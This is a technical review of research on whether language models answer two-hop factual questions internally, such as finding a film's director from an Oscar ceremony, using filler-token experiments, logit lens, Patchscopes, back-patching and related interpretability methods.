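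The dataset has only a handful of templates, and all of its Oscar questions are about acting prizes, so none goes through Best Picture or asks for a director. The scores also don't show how a model reached its answers. A model probably has to use the number 96 in some form to get from curium to Binoche, so a correct answer to that question is better evidence of composition than one about a well-known ceremony. It still doesn't show whether the model represented the year 1996 and then looked up the winner. A researcher could test that by replacing the model's internal representation of one year with that of another.

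### Why extra text might help

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death (76) plus the number of faces on a cube (6). The answer is lead. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on this question from 20 percent to 80 percent. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 each failed on all 128 attempts.

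Filler can't help an ordinary transformer by giving it more steps in sequence. Attention at each layer reads what earlier positions computed in the layers below, so the longest chain of computation from question to answer passes through each layer only once, however many positions lie between them.

Filler gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel. In the running example, the model can look for the film and its director only at the last few positions. With 300 numbers after the question, it could attempt the first lookup at hundreds of positions, and would need to find the film at only one of them early enough for the second lookup. Repeating the question has another advantage, because the model has already seen which ceremony the question is about when it reads "director" in the second copy.

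Greenblatt found that repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler, both on the multi-hop questions and on competition mathematics. The kind of filler hardly mattered on the mathematics problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of them without filler, 51 percent after counting to 300, 50 percent after a string of dots and 51 percent after 300 words of lorem ipsum.

Part of the benefit could come from something other than extra computation. A reader suggested that filler might simply signal to the model that it should answer correctly. Greenblatt then varied the sentence that introduces the filler, which barely changed Opus 4.5's score on the mathematics problems. He also can't explain why Opus 4.5, given no worked examples, scored 64.7 percent on sums of two recalled numbers without repeats and 84.7 percent with five copies of the question. Repeating the question alone helped nearly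 as much as repeating it and showing worked examples, so some of the improvement may come from helping the model adjust to the task.

Filler also helps Astra on some benchmarks, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. Five hundred counting tokens raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1 percent. Its score on the lookup questions was already 100 percent, so filler could not improve it. On a benchmark of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered its accuracy by about 14 points.

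### What researchers have read from the filler

If the model uses the extra positions for computation, their internal states should contain intermediate results, even though the text there is only dots or numbers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for these results in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their closest task to a two-hop question asks for the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital, and none of their tasks is about films or awards. For Haryana, the model has to find Chandigarh and then its final letter, *h*. The bridge is a city that the question doesn't name, but the second step requires spelling rather than another fact about the world. Filler raised accuracy on these questions from 61 to 70 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 69 to 75 percent for Kimi K2.

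Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the tasks. This is consistent with the model using the filler positions for computation, since a position can't process a question that comes after it. It is evidence against the idea that filler merely makes the model answer more carefully. When filler came after the question, counting, dots and the alphabet gave similar gains, but the same numbers or letters in scrambled order gave smaller ones.

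Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave up to 15.8 percent of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, and the filler received 13 to 18 percent. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so information reached the answer largely through the filler.

They identified this information with the *logit lens*, which converts an internal state into scores over the vocabulary. On questions that add two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. In the running example, the equivalent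 failure would be a network whose internal states contained *Green Book* but not Farrelly.

The researchers also tested filler on systems of equations, which the model solves through a chain of intermediate values. Without filler, these values appeared in order from earlier to later layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler condition therefore resembled an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, which fits the argument that extra positions let the model compute more in parallel but don't let it carry out more steps in sequence. Brauer and colleagues point out that the comparison is visual and covers one task.

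### Whether the answer depends on the filler's contents

A value can appear at a position without influencing the answer, so the researchers also used a form of activation patching. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, for example Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another person's age plus 93. They then replaced what the filler positions in the second question pass on to later positions with what those positions pass on in the first. With 100 dots of filler, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th among the candidate answers to the second question. In 13 percent of cases, it became the model's answer.

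The patch changed the model's answers to systems of equations about 35 percent of the time, but it produced the other question's answer only 6 percent of the time. When it changed an answer, it usually just disrupted the calculation. The filler therefore contributes to the answer, though the model also uses information that the patch doesn't change.

Another experiment on two-number sums gives stronger evidence that the decoded numbers themselves matter. The researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where they could most often read the first number, and this produced 93 percent of the shift they got from transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

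The researchers also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing in advance what to look for. They collected the words that scored highest across the filler positions. On the letter questions, the hidden city or element was among the top two words in 67 percent of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 62 percent of Kimi K2's, counting matches in English or Chinese. The researchers then gave the top 50 words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer, and asked what the original model had been thinking about. This raised the figures to 93 and 90 percent.

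The higher figures depend partly on inference from surrounding words. When the researchers removed everything but numbers from the lists for DeepSeek V3's two-number sums, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82 to 36 percent, because element names in the lists had been helping it work out which numbers belonged to the calculation. Replacing the true numbers with random ones also cut its success rate, to 39 percent, so it was not working from context alone.

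The method needs access to a model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4. They therefore cannot use it to check whether the year 1996 or Elizabeth Taylor's name appears at the filler positions when those models answer Greenblatt's questions. Researchers could try his award questions on DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 and look for a named bridge in those models' internal states.

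## Reading the intermediate entity out of the model's internal states

To find out whether a model retrieves *Green Book* as a step toward naming Peter Farrelly, a researcher can look for the film in the residual stream, but this requires a way to turn the stream's vectors into words. Most studies of two-hop recall use either the logit lens or Patchscopes.

### The logit lens

To turn the last layer's vector into a prediction, a transformer rescales it and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. In a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same final step to vectors from earlier layers of GPT-2. For the vector x^ℓ that leaves layer ℓ, the readout is

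p^ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm(x^ℓ) · W_U)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling, W_U is the matrix of stored token vectors, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the last layer, p is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Decoding GPT-2's earliest layers often produced nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the result was usually a fair prediction of the next word. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early predictions included "enormous" and "massive", which made sense, although the actual next word was "autoregressive".

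The lens works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the layers tend to represent the same things in the same way, though they don't have to. A model could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a similar problem in real models. The logit lens was unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, and on one passage its output for a GPT-Neo model was not interpretable before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer.

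The lens can also miss information that the model clearly has. When GPT-2 was given a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", it correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have held some record of the word in a form the lens couldn't decode. In the running example, the vector at "Awards" has to help predict the next word, "is", so *Green Book* might be present there without scoring highly. A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, instead scores words by a state's average effect on what the model will output.

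### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, the method Yang and colleagues used to look for years and countries in Mistral 7B, uses the model itself to describe a vector. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copy a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, which they write so that the model will put the vector's content into words. One such prompt lists a few names, such as Syria and Samsung, with short descriptions and ends with a bare "x". For the running example, a researcher would replace the vector at "x" with the vector at "Awards". If the model continues with "Green Book" and a description of a film, the vector contained enough information to produce that title.

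The researcher chooses which layer to copy the vector from and which layer to insert it into. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes into the last layer and no computation remains. Inserting the vector earlier gives the model more layers to process it, and lets the model write a whole title instead of scoring single tokens.

Those extra layers can also make the results misleading. If the vector at "Awards" contained only "Best Picture" and "91st", the remaining layers could look up the winner after the transfer, and the output would name a film that the original run had not found by that point. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method shows what the model can decode from a vector, which may be more than the vector stores. Inserting the vector into a late layer causes a different problem, because traces of the "x" remain in the earlier layers and can interfere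 with the words that follow.

Patchscopes also shows how a model combines the tokens of a name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, an open model, the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and decoded the vector at the name's last token. Layers 1 to 3 gave descriptions of Wales, layers 4 and 5 gave descriptions of a royal title, and layer 6 named Diana. The descriptions matched Wikipedia much less well for obscure people and things than for famous ones. If a researcher can't decode the winner of an early ceremony, it may be because the model knows little about the film.

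They also tested whether the decoded state could help the model answer two-hop questions. They used 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could recall both facts, such as one about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model alone answered about 20 percent correctly. They then took the vector from the end of the phrase describing the company and inserted it just before that phrase, where the model was processing "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose to 50 percent, compared with 36 percent when the model was prompted to think step by step. The scoring favours the method, because a question counted as correct if any combination of layers worked, but the result shows that the vector at the end of a description can contain enough information to answer the second half of a question.

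### Measuring recall and use

Yang and colleagues carried out the first systematic search for the bridge entity inside large pretrained models in a 2024 study, which also introduced the r₂(r₁(e₁)) notation. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on TwoHopFact, a dataset with 52 types of question that they built from Wikidata.

To measure the first hop, they defined an *entity recall score*, which applies the logit lens to the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity:

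EntRec^ℓ(e₂) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x^ℓ) · W_U), read at the first token of e₂

In the running example, this score is the log probability of "Green" at the position of "Awards". The researchers checked the score by putting a comma after the description, where a writer might add the name, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". In most middle and late layers, raising the score made the model more likely to write the name after the comma.

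A single score is hard to interpret, so Yang and colleagues compared the scores from two prompts. The second prompt changed either the head entity (from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation (to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model recalls Stevie Wonder, his name should score higher under the original prompt. In the running example, "Green" should score higher after "91st" than after "92nd". A model that recalled nothing would pass this test half the time by chance.

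To measure the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for the one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The director of *Green Book* is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token, the *consistency score* is

CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(Q, P) = −Σ Pᵢ log Qᵢ

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to words that are likely under the other. A higher consistency score therefore means that the two prompts lead to more similar predictions. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer. A model that has wrongly learned that someone else directed *Green Book* should still answer both prompts with that person's name if it is composing the facts.

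The researchers then changed the model's internal state to see whether more recall led to more consistency. They moved the vector in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest:

x̂(α) = x + α ∇ₓ EntRec(x)

They then calculated whether the consistency score starts to rise as α increases from zero. A positive slope counts as a success for the second hop. Chance is again one half, and a randomly initialised model scored about that. The test measures only the direction of the change, so a negligible improvement counts the same as one large enough to change the answer.

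The results below are for the best layer in each model.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, head entity changed | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The paper's summary of about 70 percent for the first hop and 60 percent for the second is based on these figures. Only the first hop improved with model size. The 7B model's result came from the last layer, whose output is not available to later positions. The 71 percent figure therefore shows that the model is inclined to output the singer's name next, but is weaker evidence that the name was available for a second lookup.

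Both tests succeeded together about 40 percent of the time, against a chance level of 25 percent. For the 7B model, the best figures were 46 percent when the head entity changed and 38 percent when the relation changed. But if the two hops were independent, tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, and tests with rates of 63 and 64 percent about 40 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because the peaks can fall in different layers, but it suggests that the joint figure adds little to the two separate ones. The joint figure doesn't show that the model uses the bridge entity on the same prompts where it recalls it.

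Some question types did much better than average. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence of both hops for up to 12 of the 52 types, or 23 percent. The standard was 80 percent for each hop separately and 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, for both together, although their summary says the models used this reasoning pathway in more than 80 percent of prompts. One type that met the combined standard in all three models asks for the national anthem of a country described by its capital or its president.

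### Why films are hard to read

TwoHopFact has no questions about awards, and only three types involve films. In two of them, the bridge is a film described by its main character, and the answer is its director (94 prompts) or its country of origin (102 prompts). The third (73 prompts) starts from a film and goes through its main character to the actor who played the part. Films are the bridge in 196 of 45,595 prompts, less than half a percent. Yang and colleagues discuss separate results for several types, including those about anthems, universities and singers, but not for any of these three, so we can learn almost nothing about films from the averages.

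Changing the relation is also a poor test for the film questions. To alter "the movie featuring Dominick Cobb as the main character", the researchers used phrases such as "the movie where Dominick Cobb does not appear". If the name Cobb alone makes the model recall *Inception*, the film will score about as highly in both versions, and the model could fail the test even though it had found the film.

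A more general difficulty is that film titles often have several tokens, and the entity recall score counts only the first. For *Green Book*, that is probably "Green", which is also a colour, a surname and the start of many other names, so a high score for "Green" at one position is ambiguous. Comparing prompts that say "91st" and "92nd" helps, because the colour should be about equally likely in both, and a difference is more likely to come from the film. Another check is to use the lens to look for "Book" at the same position. If the scores for both words rise when the prompt says "91st", that is hard to explain without the film.

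Titles that begin with a common word cause a bigger problem. *The Shape of Water* won at the 90th ceremony and *The Artist* at the 84th, so a researcher who swapped one ceremony for the other would measure the score of "The" in both cases. The result would be useless even if the model had found both films. *No Country for Old Men* would be scored as "No", and if a model's tokenizer splits *Inception* after its first two letters, that film would be scored as "In". These problems would usually push the results for films towards chance, so a low score would not show that a model fails to recall films.

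Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing winners with a distinctive first token, but that leaves out many ceremonies. Patchscopes is better suited to films because the model writes out the whole title, and an output such as "Green Book: a 2018 film" clearly refers to the film. However, the extra layers it uses may have helped find the film, so researchers who want to know where the lookup happens would do best to use both methods.

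### A readable film is not proof of composition

If "91st Academy Awards" makes a model recall many facts about the ceremony at once, as Geva and colleagues found for named subjects, the vector at "Awards" might contain *Green Book*, *Roma*, Cuarón and Farrelly. The logit lens would show "Green" near the top, Patchscopes might produce the title, and the entity recall score would be higher than for the 92nd ceremony. But the model could still reach Farrelly by the shortcut through the people who received Best Picture, without ever looking up who directed *Green Book*. In that case, erasing only the film from the vector would not change the answer.

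*Hopping Too Late* shows that being able to read the bridge entity out of a model's internal states is only weakly tied to the model answering correctly. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name, on questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They compared questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

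| Model | Bridge decoded, right answers | Bridge decoded, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

In three of the six models, the bridge was about as easy to decode when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The researchers could decode the final answer from the last position far more often when the model was right, for example 71 percent of the time against 33 percent for Llama 2 13B. The models therefore seem to find the bridge often, even when they go on to answer incorrectly. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried every pair of layers and generated three texts for each pair, which gives a 32-layer model about 3,000 chances to name the bridge for each question.

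In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, researchers trained a model on two-hop questions, rewarding it for having an internal state from which the logit lens could read the bridge entity. Accuracy without written reasoning did not improve, either with this method or with a variant that used a different readout. This suggests that recalling the bridge was not the missing step.

A readout can also miss something the model relies on. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The number of questions a model of a given size could learn, and how well it answered new ones, suggested that it had to store each fact twice. The researchers then trained classifiers, known as *probes*, to look for this duplication in the internal states, but found no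 evidence of it. Likewise, failing to find *Green Book* in a model's internal states would not prove that the model doesn't use it.

A readout is more informative when researchers can follow it through training. In the small model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the logit lens showed the answer becoming likely early in training, while the bridge entity was still unclear. The model had memorised the combined answers. Once it began to answer new combinations correctly, the lens showed the finished model's pattern, in which a representation of the bridge forms before the second hop starts. This timing is better evidence of composition than a single reading from a finished model. Researchers can't repeat this with most commercial models, because the developers don't release copies from different points in training.

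### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies, including *Hopping Too Late*, support Yang and colleagues' finding that models often represent a bridge entity the prompt does not name. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models from scratch on invented facts with up to four hops. Probes could recover all the intermediate entities at the last position before the answer, where guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time, and the models relied on those entities to answer. The entities appeared in order from shallow to deep layers in these models, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that this order does not always hold in large language models.

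The large differences between types of question have also held up, as Yang and colleagues found with countries and years in SOCRATES. The first-hop trend with model size is less secure. Among questions the models answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the bridge more easily in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, but slightly less easily in the larger Llama 2 and Pythia models than in the smaller ones. Each model answered different questions correctly, so the comparison is not a clean test of the trend. The second hop's flat trend with size fits the small gains in the SOCRATES tests, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

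Greenblatt's results show that models released since then are much better at answering two-hop questions without written steps, so the flat trend did not reflect a lasting limit on language models. It is unknown whether the improvement came from the first hop or the second, because both 2024 tests need internal states that outsiders cannot see in Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra.

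## Whether the first fact arrives early enough for the second

The second lookup can use only the layers that remain after the first, so a model can represent *Green Book* and still fail to name its director. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 32-layer model stores what it knows about film directors in layers 5 to 15. If the state at "Awards" represents *Green Book* from layer 8 onwards, layers 9 to 15 can still retrieve its director, Peter Farrelly. If the state represents the film only from layer 20, those layers have already run without that information, and the model fails to name Farrelly even though it would name him if the prompt gave the title.

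*DiscoLoop* (2026) calls this problem *depth-local storage*. A model could avoid it by storing a second copy of the fact in its later layers, which fits Johnston and colleagues' finding that small transformers seemed to need two copies of each fact. But training does little to create the second copy if the model learns about a film's director mostly from text that names the film.

### Where the bridge and the answer appear

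The timing account comes from *Hopping Too Late*, which recorded both how often and how early Patchscopes could decode the bridge at the end of the head entity's name (here, "Awards"). It did the same for the answer at the last token of the prompt, "is". The table gives the average layer at which each first became decodable. The wrong answers are again to questions for which the model knew both facts.

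| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer entity, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, when the model answered correctly, the bridge appeared about 4 to 9 layers before the answer. For the film question, this would mean that *Green Book* forms at "Awards" in the lower layers, attention carries information about it to "is" in the middle layers, and later layers at "is" retrieve Farrelly. To check the middle step, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the head entity, seven layers at a time, and used two readouts to look for the bridge at the last token. At least one of these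 checks detected information moving in 78 to 97 percent of the correctly answered questions. MLP updates at the last token also ranked the predicted word first more often than attention updates did. This is some evidence that the model looks up the answer at the last position, since in single-fact recall attention usually brings the answer from the subject's position.

The evidence that failures come from a late bridge is weaker. The bridge appeared clearly later on wrong answers in only three of the six models, and slightly earlier in two. In five models, information started moving to the last token earlier on wrong answers, so attention may have read the head entity's position before the bridge had formed there. But the researchers counted any change in the model's text as a sign of movement for wrong answers, while for right answers they counted only the loss of the correct answer. The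 looser standard for wrong answers could explain part of the earlier start.

### Feeding a late state back into an early layer

*Back-patching* tests whether the first fact arrives too late to be used in recalling the second. The researchers record the state at one position in a later layer, rerun the same prompt, and insert that state at the same position in an earlier layer. In the running example, they could take the state at "Awards" from layer 20 and insert it at layer 5. If that state represents *Green Book*, the layers that retrieve the director now run after the film has been identified.

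Back-patching at the head entity produced the correct answer for between 32 percent (Llama 2 13B) and 66 percent (Pythia 6.9B) of the questions that the models had got wrong. At the last token, it did so for 36 to 62 percent. Patching at the last token did slightly better in all four Llama models, which suggests that they fail more often at the final stage than while finding the bridge. It worked best when the state moved from upper layers to lower ones, as the timing account predicts. At the head entity, the most useful states came from the lower layers, and the researchers think these gave the model another chance at the first hop.

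These shares show how many answers back-patching could repair with the best choice of layers for each question. A question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Someone using the method on a new question would not know which pair to choose, and Biran and colleagues say it is not a practical way to answer questions. The share repaired also doesn't depend consistently on how late the bridge appears. Back-patching did best in Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge appeared slightly earlier on wrong answers than on right ones. Back-patching may help for reasons other than timing, for example by strengthening a faint representation.

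### How long the second lookup can wait

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the second hop directly by supplying the bridge entity. For the film question, this would mean taking the model's state at the end of a neutral sentence, "This is about *Green Book*", and inserting it at "Awards" in the two-hop prompt. Shi did this one layer at a time, with facts such as people's countries of citizenship. Without the insertion, the models answered 3 to 6 percent of the test questions correctly. Inserting the entity at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3 8B, raised this to 20 to 26 percent, while inserting it in late layers failed. Naming the entity in the question gave 22 to 34 percent, so insertion at the earlier layers recovered most of that accuracy.

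The model also keeps using the bridge through many layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, Shi could cut off all attention to the bridge's position from layer 24 onwards without affecting the answers, but not from much earlier. A representation of the film that forms in the lower layers therefore has to stay readable well into the upper ones.

The form of the bridge matters as well as its timing. Looped transformers reuse the same layers, so they should suffer less from the timing problem. *DiscoLoop* found that the first loop in these models often made the bridge almost perfectly decodable. But the state holding it was poorly aligned with the bridge's token embedding, the vector the model starts with when it reads the word in the text, and the models still generalised imperfectly. The reported looping in GPT-6 Astra may therefore be only part of the reason for its better multi-hop answers.

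Work on larger models gives mixed support to the idea that successive lookups need successive layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect. If this holds for factual questions, a film that first appeared at the token "Awards" in the second half would have little effect on the later token "is". However, they ran this test on only ten grade-school math problems.

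Their other result is evidence against a model looking up the facts strictly one after another. If a model did this, questions with more hops should use deeper layers. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, they found no such increase, and concluded that there is no evidence that the models use depth to combine intermediate results. They call the picture for two-hop questions "somewhat less clear". A model that answered the longer questions through shortcuts, or failed them, would also use no extra depth, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model does combine the facts.

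### When the bridge competes with the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examines questions in a harder word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". A film example is "The 91st Academy Awards' Best Picture winner's director is". When the model processes "winner", it can find *Green Book*, but it hasn't yet read "director". It can therefore look up the director only at the last few tokens.

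On 568 questions about three related people, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer (Leopold, in the Mozart example) in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4 percent, and the head entity's own spouse (Constanze) in 5.3 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, so the set evidently left out other wrong answers, and 52.3 percent is not the model's overall accuracy. The most common error was to give the bridge, which on the film question would mean answering *Green Book*.

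Later tokens can't affect how the model processes "mother", so the upper layers at that position already favour "Maria" as the next word, whether the text continues with "is" or with "'s spouse". When attention at layer 28 copies this state to the end of the prompt, it raises the score of "Maria" directly. It also allows the model to look up Maria's spouse, but only in layers 28 to 31, and the score of "Leopold" rises less than that of "Maria". Yu and colleagues say that this agrees only partly with the timing account. The bridge does arrive late, and a few of the parameters that hold the second fact still respond to it, but the bridge scores higher than the answer they produce.

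Their remedy, *back attention*, lets a lower layer read the states of higher layers. The model first runs normally. A lower layer then compares its own states, hₛ, with the states of higher layers, hₜ, and takes in what it finds there:

B = softmax(hₛW_Q (hₜW_K)ᵀ / √d′) hₜW_V W_O

The W matrices are learned weights, and d′ is the length of the vectors the layer compares. In ordinary attention, hₛ and hₜ come from the same layer. The model adds B to the lower layer's input and runs the layers above again, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computation to produce. On the film question, layer 6 at "is" could read *Green Book* from the upper layers at "winner", leaving most of the network to find Farrelly.

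They first tested back attention on small transformers trained from scratch to add two or three numbers below 100. A one-layer model got 83.8 percent right and a two-layer model got 92.5 percent. A one-layer model with back attention got 93.8 percent, with 56.7 percent of the two-layer model's parameters. A second pass through one layer did as well as a second layer, but the task was arithmetic rather than factual recall.

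They then inserted back attention at layer 6 of five pretrained models and trained only the new weights. The table shows percent accuracy before and after this change on two-hop facts from the dataset of Biran and colleagues, three arithmetic sets, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Two-hop facts | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP word problems | MultiArith word problems | StrategyQA |
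|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8 | 72.7 → 97.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 | 65.1 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7 | 74.6 → 98.5 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 | 65.4 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0 | 49.3 → 92.9 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 | 62.0 → 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1 | 51.9 → 87.4 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 | 71.5 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9 → 34.6 | 64.0 → 98.2 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 87.9 | 71.2 → 91.4 |

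The gains on two-hop facts are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading higher layers. The "before" figures come from models that had no training on these tasks, while the new weights were trained on them, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. The Mozart question offers more specific support, because back attention at the last token drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the late bridge was. The analysis of correct answers includes questions that go from a film to its production company to a city, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

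### Countries before capitals

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives some of the clearest evidence of an ordered computation, though its questions have an unusual form. The model has to infer the task from examples. Given "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," it should continue with Ottawa. The bridge between Oshawa and Ottawa is Canada, but the prompt doesn't say that the task involves countries or capitals.

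In Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, two neighbouring attention heads in layer 24 had an especially strong influence on the bridge. The researchers copied these heads' output from a prompt that asked for telephone codes into one that asked for capitals. If the heads represent a country, the model should then name the capital of the country in the first prompt. It did so more than 40 percent of the time, and at least 73 percent of the time that capital was among the model's ten most likely answers. Before the change, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads can't have just copied the answer from the first prompt, because that answer was a telephone code.

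Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the examples involved capitals or codes, and hardly to the country. The model therefore seems to identify the country first and then determine which fact about it the prompt calls for. With only two examples in the prompt instead of 20, the layer 24 heads already distinguished between countries but had much less influence.

Gemma 2 2B was much less accurate. With 20 examples, it answered 72 percent of city-to-capital questions correctly, but only 26 percent of university-to-capital questions and 23 percent of landmark-to-telephone-code questions. It has heads that play a similar role, in layers 15 and 22 of 26, but they had weaker effects and separated countries less cleanly. The researchers think that larger models have more specialised components. These results suggest that the small model fails at least partly because its representation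 of the country is weak, not only because it forms late.

The same team tried puzzles about 36 companies, such as going from a product to the founder of the company that makes it. These puzzles are closer to film questions than puzzles about capitals are, because films and companies are both very numerous and made by particular people. Gemma 2 27B scored 73.5 percent from product to founder and 88.6 percent from founder to headquarters. Six pairs of heads in layers 22 to 35, less than 1 percent of the model's heads, carried most of the influence of the bridge, though the effects were weaker than for countries.

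### When the answer appears before the bridge

If the computation were strictly ordered, Farrelly should never appear before *Green Book*. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this on MQuAKE with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using the same Patchscopes setup as *Hopping Too Late*. For questions the models answered correctly, it recorded when the first bridge became decodable at the head entity and when the answer did at the last token. The results for Llama 3 8B follow.

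| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

The last column covers only questions for which the researchers could decode both entities. On average, the answer appeared before the first bridge only on four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the bridge came first on average even on those questions, at layer 5.4 against 9.5 for the answer. But in Llama 3 8B, the answer came first on more than a third of the two-hop questions, although the bridge came first on average.

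To explain this, the researchers extend the account of single-fact recall by Geva and colleagues. In their *recall-and-extract* account, the lower layers recall each fact with some probability, and they do so at the last token as well as at the head entity. The answer can therefore become available at the last token before the model has settled on the bridge, and attention in the upper layers then picks it out. For the film question, their formula becomes

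P(Farrelly) ≈ P(ordered route) × P(*Green Book* | 91st ceremony) × P(Farrelly | *Green Book*) + P(direct route) × P(Farrelly | direct route) + other routes

The ordered route goes through the film. The direct route links the question as a whole to Farrelly, much like the shortcuts described earlier.

The researchers tested whether early recall at the last token affects the answer. They ran each question with noise added to the head entity, then copied single states from that run into a normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers at the last few tokens lowered that probability more than damaging the head entity's position, especially with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the head entity's position mattered much more. Early recall at the end of the prompt therefore seems to influence answers mainly in GPT-J, the weaker model. Early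 recall could also explain why back-patching works, because inserting a later state may make early recall of the answer more likely without restarting the second hop.

### Does this refute the ordered account?

*Layer-Order Inversion* refutes the strict version, in which every correct answer to a multi-hop question comes from looking up one fact after another in successive layers. Biran and colleagues had already said that other routes probably exist. The paper's two-hop averages agree with theirs, and an ordered route would produce the larger effect of the head entity in Llama 3 8B. I think several routes most likely run together, with the ordered one usually contributing more on two-hop questions in more capable models.

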